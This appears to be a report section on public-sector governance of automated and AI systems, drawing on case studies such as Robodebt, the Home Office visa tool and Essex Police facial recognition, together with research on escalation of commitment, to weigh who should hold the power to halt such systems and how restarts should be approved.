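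| Canada | The deputy head or Treasury Board approves the launch of higher-impact systems; departments control live use | Automated administrative decisions | Not automatically | No equivalent list of waivers, but impact assessments are public |

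## Public sector AI systems that were stopped, and some that were not

Officials can hold the power to halt a system and still not use it. Five cases from Australia, the UK and the Netherlands suggest what makes public bodies act. Outside pressure led to three of the halts, and the organisation's own tests or errors prompted the other two. It is not clear in any of the five that one accountable official, equivalent to a British SRO, personally gave the order.

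### Robodebt continued for years despite legal doubts

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments. The government compared the income people had reported with their tax records and sent them debt notices if the two did not match. According to The New Daily (2023), the scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each.

The fault lay in income averaging, which spread a person's yearly income evenly across the year, even though Australian welfare payments depend on income in each fortnight. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half, averaging gave them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. They therefore appeared to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

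Robodebt was simple automation rather than AI. Its lessons about stopping a system still apply, because a person who spots a fault in either kind has to reach someone with the power to act on it. Robodebt should have been easier to stop than most AI systems, since anyone could check the calculation by hand.

In 2014, when the scheme was still a proposal, Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the Department of Human Services, expressed reservations about the lack of testing (Macdonald, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, 2023). Mark Gladman, one of the department's senior lawyers, raised concerns in 2017. He and other senior public servants said they had questioned the scheme's legality but nobody had acted (InDaily, *Govt robodebt legal advice 'lame, unconvincing'*, 2023). Catherine Holmes, who led the later Royal Commission, called the department's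 legal advice on averaging "about as lame as you can get".

None of these officials could stop the scheme alone, because that power lay with ministers and the heads of departments. Stuart Robert, one of the ministers responsible, denied dismissing his department secretary's advice that the scheme was illegal. He told the Commission that he had taken it to the prime minister, Scott Morrison, "within two hours" (InDaily's *Morrison Govt minister denies dismissing advice that robodebt was illegal* (2023)). If that is right, a warning from the head of a department could reach the prime minister within hours, while doubts raised by people lower down had led to no action for years.

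The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, five years after Collins expressed reservations and two years after Gladman did. The government settled with the victims for A$1.2 billion in 2020.

The Royal Commission's July 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Albanese, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). It also examined the lawyers, the appeal tribunal, the Ombudsman and the information commissioner as checks that might have ended the scheme but "did not or could not" (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023). Some of these checks had limited powers. A tribunal normally decides one person's case, so a claimant can win without ending the method for anyone else. A department's lawyers see the whole scheme, but they can only advise. The Australian Government has since agreed that the checks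 should have stopped Robodebt long before the court did.

Macdonald reports that some public servants told the Commission they felt silenced when they raised concerns, and that a few left the public service. A named official with a duty to answer legal warnings in writing might have made Gladman's concerns harder to ignore. That official would still have needed ministers to give up the money the scheme was meant to recover.

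### The Home Office withdrew its visa tool before a hearing

The UK Home Office used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applicants red, amber or green for risk. It had done so since at least 2015, according to Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020). The tool was probably simpler than most modern AI, but like the benefits tools described earlier, it sorted cases before an official decided them.

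The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, challenged the tool with help from Foxglove, a legal non-profit. They argued that it was irrational and broke equality law, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) explains. Part of their complaint was about confirmation bias. According to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), an account by JCWI's barristers, the Home Office encouraged officials to rely on the rating in their decisions. An official who opens a file marked red may look harder for reasons to refuse, and each refusal then seems to confirm the rating.

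According to *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* (Trendall, 2020), JCWI filed its claim in June 2020 and asked the High Court to suspend the tool until the Home Office had completed a full review. On 3 August the government's lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool. It did so on 7 August, and the court did not have to rule.

The Home Office took only four days to withdraw a tool it had used for at least five years, so the tool had probably not stayed in use for lack of a way to turn it off. The department said it had already been reviewing the tool, and it may have been preparing to replace it. But the timing suggests that the lawsuit forced the decision. A court claim sets a date by which the department must defend the system or give it up, while officials can leave a complaint unanswered for months. The department also faced a real risk of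 losing, since South Wales Police lost the Bridges case in the same month, partly because it had not checked its facial recognition software for bias.

The government's letter had some features of a good order to pause. Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm* (2020) reports that it promised a redesign by 30 October, 12 weeks after the tool went out of use, along with equality and data protection assessments. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* reports that the Home Secretary, Priti Patel, also pledged a review covering unconscious bias. The lawyers wrote on the Home Secretary's behalf, so the decision was formally a minister's, but that does not show whether Patel, the permanent secretary or the manager of the visa service first decided to concede.

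### Doctors' bodies and the Foresight model

Foresight was paused over a concern about GP data, not about its accuracy. NHS England and its partners were developing the model to predict patients' future health from their past medical events. They trained it on de-identified records from 57 million people, roughly the whole population of England. Researchers at University College London and King's College London were testing it in a national pilot, according to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025).

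The data included GP records that the NHS had collected for research on Covid-19. The joint GP computing committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said nobody had told it that the records were also being used to train an AI model. The committee called for a pause and asked NHS England to refer itself to the ICO (RCGP, 2025).

The college published its concerns on 4 June 2025, and NHS England had paused the project by 8 June (Ball, 2025, *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*). The committee had raised the matter earlier, so more than four days passed between the first warning and the pause, but this was still much faster than for Robodebt or the visa tool.

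The doctors' bodies had no authority over Foresight, but they had influence because GPs are legally responsible for their patients' records as data controllers, and NHS England needs their cooperation for other projects too. The pause also caused little disruption because Foresight was still in testing. NHS England did not need a fallback or extra staff, and no patient waited longer for treatment.

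Performance monitoring would not have caught this problem, because a model can predict heart attacks perfectly and still be trained on data that its developers had no permission to use. An SRO could have found it before training began by asking whether the people responsible for the records knew about the new purpose.

The doctors objected after the model had been trained on the records, so the pause could not prevent that use. According to its *Foresight AI* page (2025), last edited in July, NHS England still hoped to add clinicians' notes, blood tests and scans, and to use the model beyond Covid-19 research.

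### Amsterdam ended Smart Check after its own pilot

In 2021, Amsterdam began work on Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for further investigation. According to the city's entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms, the model learned from past cases and used 15 pieces of data about each application, and an employee checked every application it selected.

Early tests found bias, so the city revised the model. It then tried the new version on live applications, but some biases remained, including one against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. A joint investigation by MIT Technology Review (2025), Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported that the pilot showed the system was neither fair nor effective. The city abandoned the system despite having spent a great deal of time and money on it.

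Smart Check is the only one of the five cases in which a planned test of a live system led directly to its end. The city had stated in the register that it would decide after the pilot whether the new way of working was better for residents. Ending Smart Check therefore meant deciding against a full launch, and nobody had to reopen a settled decision or admit that a launch had been a mistake.

The failed correction also shows the risk of restarting a system after a fix. Removing a bias from a model's results on old cases does not guarantee fair results on live cases, because the new applicants may differ from the old ones. If Amsterdam had relied on the earlier tests, the revised model would have gone live with a bias against women.

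The city later gave the journalists several versions of the model and data on how it had scored real applicants. This let outsiders examine why the model had failed, which is rarely possible when a public body quietly withdraws a tool.

### Essex Police paused facial recognition after three mistakes in nine days

The Essex Police case is the best documented of the five and the closest to a pause by an SRO. The force has used live facial recognition since August 2024 to look for wanted and missing people in crowds. Its software comes from the Israeli company Corsight.

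| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A false match leads officers to approach the wrong person in Southend |
| February 2025 | Cambridge researchers test the system with 188 actors |
| May 2025 | Campaigners and journalists criticise the force's checks for bias |
| 18 to 26 August 2025 | Three more false matches, then the pause |
| November 2025 | The ICO audits the force, which also consults its ethics committee |
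| March 2026 | The pause becomes public |
| April 2026 | The force starts using the system again |

By then the force had scanned about 2.6 million faces in 76 deployments, with four false matches and 120 arrests, according to *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026). Detective Superintendent Stephen Jennings wrote the assessment and is also an authorising officer for the deployments, so the force relied on the same person to approve the system's use and assess its fairness.

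The first false match came from a low-quality photograph on the watchlist. Corsight and the force changed the software to reject such images, but on 18 August 2025 it accepted one of only 1.9 kilobytes and produced another false match. The force apparently did not find out that the fix had failed until then.

Two more false matches followed on 23 and 26 August, and the force paused deployments on the 26th. The force later blamed image quality rather than the algorithm for all three. That explanation fits the first mistake well but the third poorly. The third photograph was more than twice the recommended file size, and the software gave the match a score of 75, far above the 55 needed for an alert. The photograph did show a missing child from the side, which makes matching harder, but the force's new minimum image sizes would probably not have kept it off the watchlist.

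### Why the force stopped, and who decided

The force has given two reasons for the pause. Jennings links it first to the three false matches. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) says the force decided to pause after receiving the Cambridge study, which had found a difference between ethnic groups. Both could be true, because the Cambridge study had probably arrived by late August, at about the time of the false matches. The force received a second study, from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), three months after the Cambridge one, and had results from both by 20 November.

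In May 2025, Big Brother Watch's *Essex Police did not conduct “detailed” testing of facial recognition* (2025) had already argued that Essex Police was relying on shaky evidence about bias. The force had based part of its case on tests of a different company's algorithm, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* (2026). The force carried on for another three months, although it had already commissioned the two studies.

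Lloyd's *Live Facial Recognition Legal Mandate* names Assistant Chief Constable Simon Wilson as the system's SRO. In November, during the pause, Wilson and Jennings presented the project to the county's ethics committee, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025). But the force's statements attribute the decision to pause to "the force" or "we", and Jennings does not say who made it. The order may have come from Wilson, the chief constable or the board that oversees facial recognition.

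The power to stop a single deployment is much clearer. The Essex Police policy (2026) gives the Silver Commander, who runs the operation on the day, "absolute discretion to suspend or terminate the deployment". A superintendent must authorise each deployment, and a chief officer can veto it beforehand under a separate procedure (Essex Police, 2026). Neither the Silver Commander's power nor the chief officer's veto clearly extends to pausing the whole programme. The policy makes the Facial Recognition Strategic Board the senior oversight body but does not explicitly give it the power to pause the programme.

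The rules do make a pause easy to carry out. Each authorisation expires, normally after no more than seven consecutive days, and officers then need a new one. Superintendents can therefore pause the programme simply by not signing. A benefits tool, by contrast, usually keeps running until someone switches it off. A department could copy the police arrangement by authorising a high-risk tool for, say, three months at a time, so that a hesitant SRO would have to approve its continued use in writing.

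The numerical limit was too high to be useful here. Wilson, as SRO, was responsible for a limit of one false alert per 1,000 faces, which would have allowed about 2,600 false alerts by the time of the pause. The force had recorded four, or about one per 650,000 faces. Officers acted because three false alerts in nine days, after one in the previous year, suggested that something had changed. A trigger based on a sudden rise in errors would have reflected that judgement better than a fixed rate.

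### Two studies that disagreed less than they seemed to

When the force had to decide whether to restart, it had two studies that appeared to conflict. Cambridge found a statistically significant difference between ethnic groups in how often the system recognised people on the watchlist, while the NPL found none at the force's settings.

| | Cambridge | NPL |
|---|---|---|
| How the researchers tested it | Actors walked past police vans in Chelmsford | The software searched footage of five earlier deployments in London and South Wales |
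| People on the watchlist correctly identified | 50.7% | 89% |
| Gap measured | About 10 points between Black and white people | 8 points between Black and white men |
| Statistically significant? | Yes | No |

The gaps were almost the same size, and both studies found that the system was more likely to recognise Black people. Both gaps exceed the five points that CDDO allows in its second-highest risk tier, although CDDO's model does not bind the police. Chance could explain the gap in the NPL's sample, but this does not show that the true gap is zero.

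A higher recognition rate for Black people means that a wanted Black person is more likely to be caught than a wanted white person. The ethics committee advised the force not to ignore either study and suggested asking the two teams to work out together why their results differed. Force leaders also consulted Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, who said that lowering the alert threshold from 55 to 51 would identify 1.7% more people but might not be worth a 0.23% rise in false alarms. The force kept the threshold at 55.

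There was less evidence on false matches. The force says neither study found evidence of a disproportionate effect. But Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that four of the six people misidentified in the Cambridge test were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample. If everyone were equally likely to be misidentified, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. Six mistakes are too few to establish whether the effect is disproportionate, but they are a reason to keep checking.

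### What the restart shows

The force resumed deployments in April 2026, about seven months after the pause. It had tightened the rules on image size, and Corsight said it had changed the algorithm to reduce the gap between groups. In the first 22 deployments, the system scanned 353,000 faces and led to 57 arrests with no false matches, according to company figures in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*.

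That is encouraging but weak evidence that the fixes worked. At the old rate of one false match in 650,000 faces, the force would have expected about 0.5 false matches in 353,000, so it had a better than 50% chance of seeing none even if nothing had improved. The force also cannot use these figures to measure the gap in recognition, because it does not know how many wanted people walked past the cameras unnoticed. If officers are now using a changed algorithm, both studies describe an older version, and the force needs a new test.

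The force had stopped before the ICO's audit, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), and the ICO did not order the pause. The force consented to the audit (ICO's *Essex Police*, 2026). The ICO's main contribution was to make the pause public, nearly seven months after it began. In a later report on five police forces, the ICO made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer.

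### Who caused each halt

| Case | Main fault | Time from warning to halt | Who made the decision | What moved them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Unlawful calculation of debts | About five years from the first internal doubts | Federal Court ruled it unlawful | A court case |
| Visa streaming tool | Alleged discrimination by nationality | About two months from the court claim, after at least five years of use | Home Office, on behalf of the Home Secretary | A charity's lawsuit |
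| Foresight | Use of GP data without doctors' knowledge | By four days after the college's public statement | NHS England | Doctors' bodies |
| Smart Check | Bias and poor results | At the end of a planned pilot, after one attempt at a fix | City of Amsterdam | Its own test results |
| Essex facial recognition | False matches and a gap between ethnic groups | Ten months from the first false match, three from public criticism | Essex Police, with no officer named | New errors and a study it had commissioned |

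The times are not strictly comparable, because some are measured from a private doubt and others from a lawsuit or a public statement. But the gap between Robodebt and the rest is too large for the starting points alone to explain.

Courts mattered in more cases than the table shows. Essex Police says that case law influenced its decision to commission the two studies, and the NPL reused a method it had used to test another company's software after the Bridges judgment. A 2020 ruling against another police force therefore contributed to the evidence Essex Police had in 2025, without anyone having to sue Essex Police.

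How quickly each body acted corresponds more closely to what it would lose by stopping than to the seriousness of the fault. Robodebt did the most documented harm and took longest to end, while NHS England paused Foresight before anyone had shown that it harmed a patient. Essex officers could return to ordinary methods of finding suspects, and neither Amsterdam nor NHS England had a finished service to replace. Ending Robodebt meant giving up money that the government expected to recover and admitting that it had taken hundreds of millions of dollars unlawfully.

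It also mattered who received the warning. In Essex, the people running the deployments recorded each false match themselves, and their own force had the power to stop the deployments. At the Department of Human Services, the lawyers who doubted the scheme had to persuade people who wanted it to continue. An SRO can shorten the time between a warning and a decision only if staff know whom to warn and the SRO can act on the warning.

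### How much five public cases can prove

These cases are known because somebody published them, so they are a poor guide to how often each kind of halt happens. Lawsuits are easy to find because campaigners announce their victories, but an SRO who switches off a faulty tool has no reason to publicise it. The Essex pause was hard to spot until the ICO mentioned it, although anyone checking the force's list of deployments could have noticed that the entries had stopped.

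The opposite error, missing a case, is just as likely. A system never becomes a case if nobody notices the harm it does, or if staff complain about it but nobody investigates. Researchers also cannot classify retirements that an agency does not explain, such as those at DHS.

Even a random sample of five halts would be weak evidence. If SROs had personally ordered none of the five, they could still have ordered up to 45% of all halts, at the 95% confidence level. The missing names weaken the evidence further, because Wilson may have ordered the Essex pause.

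The cases are more useful for disproving general claims. Robodebt shows that early internal warnings do not always stop an unlawful system. Essex Police and Amsterdam show that a public body can halt its own system without a court order, and the visa tool shows that a department can withdraw one within days of deciding to. To find out how often officials stop systems this way, researchers would need a record of every pause, including the short and embarrassing ones, with the date, the cause and the name of the person who ordered it.

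## Whether the officer who answers for the benefits will use the power

An SRO who has the authority to halt an AI system may still have strong reasons to keep it running. Government Project Delivery says SROs "must champion the project" so that colleagues and outsiders keep supporting it, and should be its "driving force". The appointment letter sets objectives and performance criteria for delivering the project. An SRO who pauses a tool has to explain why the savings they promised have not arrived. Yet the same official owns the project's main risks and is supposed to notice when it is no longer worth continuing.

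Even an unbiased SRO could make the wrong decision by counting only the costs to the department. In the benefits example, a pause costs £6,000 a week in caseworkers' time, while leaving the tool on has an expected cost of £7,800 a week in misplaced claims. Suppose £100 of the £400 cost of each misplaced claim is staff time and £300 is hardship for the claimant. The department then bears only £1,950 of the expected weekly cost of misplaced claims, so leaving the tool on costs it less than pausing.

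### Do people persist with their own failing decisions?

Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for putting more resources into a failing course of action after committing to it. *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976) reports the founding experiment, in which about 240 people imagined that they ran a company's finances. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million, while others learned that somebody else had already chosen. They then saw how the divisions had performed over five years and divided another $20 million between them. When the chosen division had done badly, the people who had picked it gave it far more of the new money than those who had not.

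If SROs behave the same way, the official who signed the go-live decision is a poor judge of whether to reverse it. But later researchers have had mixed results with this experiment. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in Economics and Business Review (2021), repeated it with 365 people and found no escalation. Participants invested more in whichever division looked more promising. The sample was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small effect. However, the researchers left out a step in which the original participants justified their first choice in writing, as an SRO who has signed a business case has also done.

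Other attempts had mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose plans were registered in advance, found partial support for the original result. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) found that people reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the first investment themselves.

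Experiments in which people actually earn something give a better idea of how strongly past effort can influence them. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020), people worked to earn a lottery ticket and were then offered a free swap for a clearly better one, but 23% kept the worse ticket. Only about a third of this effect came from people's general tendency to value what they already own. Past effort therefore makes some people persist, but not everyone.

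Only a few of these studies tested managers. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions*, Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) gave 123 employees of an international engineering firm a decision based on the firm's own business. The firm had spent $60,000 of the $100,000 it had set aside to win a sale, but the customer would probably choose a competitor. The employees could stop and lose $60,000, or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20% chance of recovering everything. Continuing had an expected loss of $80,000 (80% of $100,000), so stopping was better by $20,000.

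Half of the employees were told to assume that they had approved the spending, and the other half that a predecessor had. The results gave "conditional support" to changing the decision-maker to reduce escalation. The researchers also tested whether reassuring people that the original decision had been reasonable would reduce it, and found no support for this. A department therefore should not expect that promising an SRO no blame will be enough to make them willing to stop a deployment.

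These experiments all used short, simplified decisions. An SRO may spend years on a project while colleagues and ministers watch, which could strengthen the SRO's attachment to it or bring in people who challenge that attachment. *Early termination of failing projects*, a review of the research, proposed following a real portfolio of projects over time to see how several causes combine. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled earlier studies and described many causes of escalation, so removing the SRO's personal responsibility would address only part of the problem.

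### A new decision-maker can inherit the attachment

The usual remedy is to have one person start a project and another decide whether to continue it. *Vicarious Entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009) tested whether this still works when the second person feels a connection to the first. Participants took over from someone whose investment or new employee had performed badly.

The table gives the size of the effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. A *d* of 0.5 is conventionally a medium effect. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the sample sizes.

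| Participants | How the researchers created a connection | Effect on further commitment (*d*) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 students | Imagining the first investor's thoughts and feelings | 0.58 | 0.04 to 1.1 |
| 54 students | Writing about a day in the first manager's life from his point of view | 0.59 | 0.05 to 1.1 |
| 33 economics students | Writing about a time they had worked with others | 0.96 | 0.2 to 1.7 |

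In every experiment, the people who felt more connected committed more to the failing choice. The samples were small and the ranges are wide, so the true effects could be anywhere from negligible to very large. The consistent direction still suggests a risk in replacing an SRO with their deputy, who may have helped write the business case and may want to protect a colleague. Gunia and colleagues recommend bringing in true outsiders.

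Someone who had no part in the original decision can also like the project. In *Preference-based escalation*, Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009) found in two experiments that people persisted with a chosen option because they preferred it. Responsibility for the choice increased persistence only by strengthening that preference. People who preferred the option but had not chosen it persisted about as much as those who had. A department should therefore ask what someone thinks of an AI system, as well as whether they approved it, before giving them the power to halt it.

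### Bad news, technical knowledge and time

An SRO can act only on problems they hear about. Barton and colleagues describe an older concern that people filter bad news as it moves up an organisation, because nobody wants to deliver it and those closest to a project tend to give optimistic forecasts. The suggested remedy was to reward honest reporting as much as success, though their experiment did not test it. Government Project Delivery expects sponsoring bodies to support SROs who are honest about risks. An SRO needs to give the same support to an analyst who reports that the tool is getting worse.

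Decision-makers do not necessarily avoid bad news. In three experiments, Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) found that people whose first decision had gone badly did not search for information in a biased way, contrary to a widely cited earlier study. It is therefore worth giving SROs direct access to the test results instead of a summary by the project team, although SROs may still not act on the results.

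SROs also have to understand what the results mean. The compulsory training for new SROs is a short course on the fundamentals of the role, and SROs of GMPP projects normally attend a major projects academy as well. The other courses listed in the SRO guide cover transformation and contract management, not AI. An SRO without a technical background may have to ask the principal technologist whether an eight-point gap between groups is serious, even though the technologist is accountable for the evaluation that should have caught it.

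Laura Gilbert told a committee that departments gave the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence a mixed reception, and that the civil service had preconceptions about who technologists are, according to a UK Parliament transcript. An SRO who shares those preconceptions may discount a technical warning, although this was one person's account of one team and was not about SROs.

Official guidance cannot fully make up for what an SRO doesn't know about AI. Kalbir Sohi, the government's first chief AI officer, said that much of its AI Playbook was already out of date and that a new version would soon be wrong too (Trendall, 2026). Sohi also felt "overwhelmed" by the number of AI developments and requests. An SRO who oversees a small AI tool alongside another job has much less time to keep up.

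Frequent changes of SRO would make this worse, because each new one has to learn the system. Government Project Delivery wants SROs to stay for the whole project where possible, or at least until a set milestone. If the SRO of a GMPP project wants to leave for another central government post, the head of NISTA must agree, and good practice is a handover of at least a month. These expectations don't show how long SROs actually stay. A change of SRO can also help, because a successor has fewer past decisions of their own to defend. In the first month, a department could ask the new SRO to review the go-live evidence and decide whether they would have signed it.

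### The case for one named owner

If several people can halt an AI system, each may wait for another to do it. Robodebt ran for years despite several possible checks. Giving the power to the SRO makes it clear who failed to act. The SRO also knows what a pause would do to the service, including how long claimants would have to wait. And the SRO has a personal reason to act early, because a scandal would probably damage their career more than a short pause.

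Arthur Sidney, a lawyer and former congressional chief of staff, argues in Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority* that US agencies should name someone who can halt or narrow the use of a system without first going through legal, procurement, technical and managerial reviews. He also wants records of who approved the system, what limits they set and who chose to keep relying on it. He does not argue that this person should be independent of the team using the AI, so an SRO with a clear power to suspend live use would qualify.

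Being answerable may not reliably make people better at stopping. *Deescalation strategies* compared ways of reducing people's commitment to losing courses of action, including holding them accountable for how they made a decision instead of for how it turned out. In 2021 Schulz-Hardt and other researchers repeated the study as closely as they could and did not find the original effects, so they ran a second experiment with stronger accountability. FORRT, which keeps a record of replications, lists the attempt as failed. Judging SROs on their reasoning may still be fairer than judging them on results, but there is little evidence that it would make them more willing to halt a system.

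The argument for a single owner also does not show that the owner has to be the SRO. A department could make one person accountable for the benefits and another for whether the system is safe to keep using. This would still follow Government Project Delivery's rule against sharing accountability, because each person would be accountable for a different matter.

### The case for someone who gains nothing

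The strongest reason to separate the two jobs is that an independent officer has no savings target to miss. An Adobe executive who runs AI and data governance argues in *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) that most companies have people who can flag a problem with an AI model but not stop it. The decision to stop a model usually belongs to someone whose main job is to release products and bring in revenue.

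Adobe named an owner for every AI system and set up a central steering committee to handle escalated problems. The committee reports to the trust and security organisation instead of the product team, so whoever can refuse a deployment does not report to someone who benefits from it. The Adobe executive who describes this arrangement helps to run it and gives no example of a system it stopped, so the article is better evidence that such a structure is workable than that it leads to more or better halts.

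A government department could similarly give the power to a senior risk official who reports directly to the accounting officer. A small council with no one suitable could ask a neighbouring council to provide an officer, and provide one in return.

Independence also has drawbacks. An independent officer depends on the project team for test results and may not hear about a fault until it is serious. They may also be too cautious, because people would blame them for a harmful system but not for the queue that builds up during a pause. In the earlier council example, the first late decision came 15 weeks after the pause, when the officer who ordered the pause might no longer be involved.

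A separate reporting line does not guarantee a neutral view either. US chief AI officers, for instance, also have to promote AI adoption. An officer who has spent two years encouraging staff to use AI might prefer to keep a doubtful tool running, as the volunteers in Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' experiments did. The officer's performance targets should therefore not include the number of AI tools in use or the money they save.

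### The case for fixed rules or a board

People can also decide when to stop before they become attached to a project. Doerflinger et al. (2017) tested a simple version of this idea in three experiments, one based on a standard escalation exercise and two on poker. Participants who made a specific plan to stop and think at a critical point were less likely to persist with a failing course of action.

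The experiments are useful evidence for planning reviews in advance. An SRO could write before launch, "If accuracy falls below 92%, I will review the latest errors that afternoon and decide whether to pause." The experiments support a compulsory review more directly than an automatic switch-off, because the participants planned to reconsider, not to stop whatever they found. An automatic switch-off would also stop the system after a false alarm.

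Board members can challenge an SRO who has become too attached to a project, and an SRO may find it easier to accept a collective decision than to admit a personal mistake. A board can also compare projects and notice that one team keeps asking for more time.

But a board that approved the launch has a reason to defend that decision. Members who have worked with the SRO for years may also feel the kind of connection that Gunia and colleagues tried to create in their experiments. Capacity is another problem. Van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet argue in *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI* that organisations are adopting generative AI faster than their central teams can review it. A board that meets monthly could set the rules for halting a tool and review past pauses, but it would be too slow to deal with a fault that appears on a Friday evening.

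### Either can halt, both must restart

A department could let either the SRO or an independent officer order a pause, but require both to approve a restart. The service owner could still switch the system off in an emergency.

Suppose each officer would halt a faulty tool 60% of the time and a sound one 10% of the time. The result depends on the rule for halting a tool and on whether the officers decide independently.

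| Who must agree to a halt | Chance of halting a faulty tool | Chance of halting a sound tool |
|---|---|---|
| One officer acting alone | 60% | 10% |
| Either of two, judging independently | 84% | 19% |
| Either of two, but one copies the other half the time | 72% | 14.5% |
| Both of two, judging independently | 36% | 1% |

Letting either officer pause a tool catches many more faulty tools, but it nearly doubles unnecessary pauses. Requiring both to agree would make it too hard to stop a faulty tool. Much of the benefit of having two officers disappears if one often defers to the other, so each should record a view before they talk.

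At a restart, the risk is that both officers approve a tool that is still faulty. If each would approve a faulty tool 30% of the time, two officers deciding independently would both approve it 9% of the time. If one copied the other half the time, both would approve it about 20% of the time. A second signature is especially useful at a restart, when the backlog adds to the pressure to approve.

The disadvantage is deadlock. If each officer independently approves a sound tool 90% of the time, both will approve it 81% of the time, so nearly one sound tool in five stays off for longer than it should. The accounting officer could settle disagreements within a fixed period, say five working days. Both officers should give their reasons in writing, so that neither can block a restart indefinitely by doing nothing.

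### When caution is the bigger risk

Making AI easier to halt could make public bodies even slower to use it. CDDO says the most common failure in departments is "not deploying at all", which it attributes to unclear standards. It has also seen some teams apply too many controls and others too few. CDDO gives no figures for any of this, but the concern is plausible because an official is probably more likely to face a select committee for launching a faulty tool than for never launching a good one.

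Delay can still be expensive. Suppose a new tool would put 20 more benefit claims a week in the right order than caseworkers do now. At £400 a claim, plus £6,000 a week for the caseworkers' time, each week's delay costs £14,000. A ten-week delay costs £140,000, but it produces no incident report or complaint, because claimants do not know what they have missed.

Government leaders have been pressing for faster change. The UK government's long-term plan for digital services said progress over 15 years had not been "fast or systemic enough". According to Trendall, Christine Bellamy, a senior official at the Government Digital Service, said it would be dangerous for the government to opt out of AI agents. Bellamy's and Sohi's jobs both involve getting departments to use digital technology, so they have a professional interest in adoption.

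Sohi wants the government to take more risk only where it can do so safely, and to be open about where it cannot. He previously worked at Spotify and Meta, and said both were clear about where they were taking risks and where they were not. An SRO could follow this advice by quickly approving a tool that summarises meetings while insisting on full testing for one that ranks benefit claims.

A system can be easier to launch when there is a reliable way to halt it. If staff can switch a tool off within minutes and the old process still works, the SRO can safely try it on 5% of cases before every question is answered. The SRO would have to be much more certain at the start if switching it off took weeks. CDDO also exempts common low-risk uses from board review, which removes delay where a mistake would do little harm.

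A refusal does not have to end a project either. The government held back the wider launch of GOV.UK Chat over its accuracy, but the chatbot was fully part of the GOV.UK App by late June 2026, Trendall reported.

How a department treats an official after a mistake may influence the official's next decision. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that persisting with a failing project and giving up too soon on a promising one had different effects on managers' later tendency to escalate commitment. A department that reviews only harmful launches, or only unnecessary pauses, will teach its SROs to fear that mistake and overlook the other.

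### Stopping work in factories and cockpits

Some industries make it routine for staff to stop work. At Toyota, assembly-line workers who notice a fault can pull a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops if they cannot fix the problem by the end of that stage. Many airlines let either pilot call off a landing. The crew then climbs away and discusses the reason later.

In both cases, the person raising the alarm does not have to prove a serious fault, and a false alarm does little harm. A worker may hold up a line for a few minutes, and an abandoned landing uses extra fuel and time. Pausing an AI tool can be far more disruptive if the department has no fallback, so giving staff permission to stop it may achieve little until the department has made stopping less disruptive.

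A benefits department could start by letting any caseworker who thinks the tool has misjudged a claim take it out and sort it by hand, without asking a manager. If staff removed several claims of the same type in one day, the service owner would have to explain the problem by the end of that day or pause the tool for that type of claim. The SRO would see how often staff removed claims. If they removed none for months, the SRO could add a few claims with known errors to the queue to find out whether anyone was still checking.
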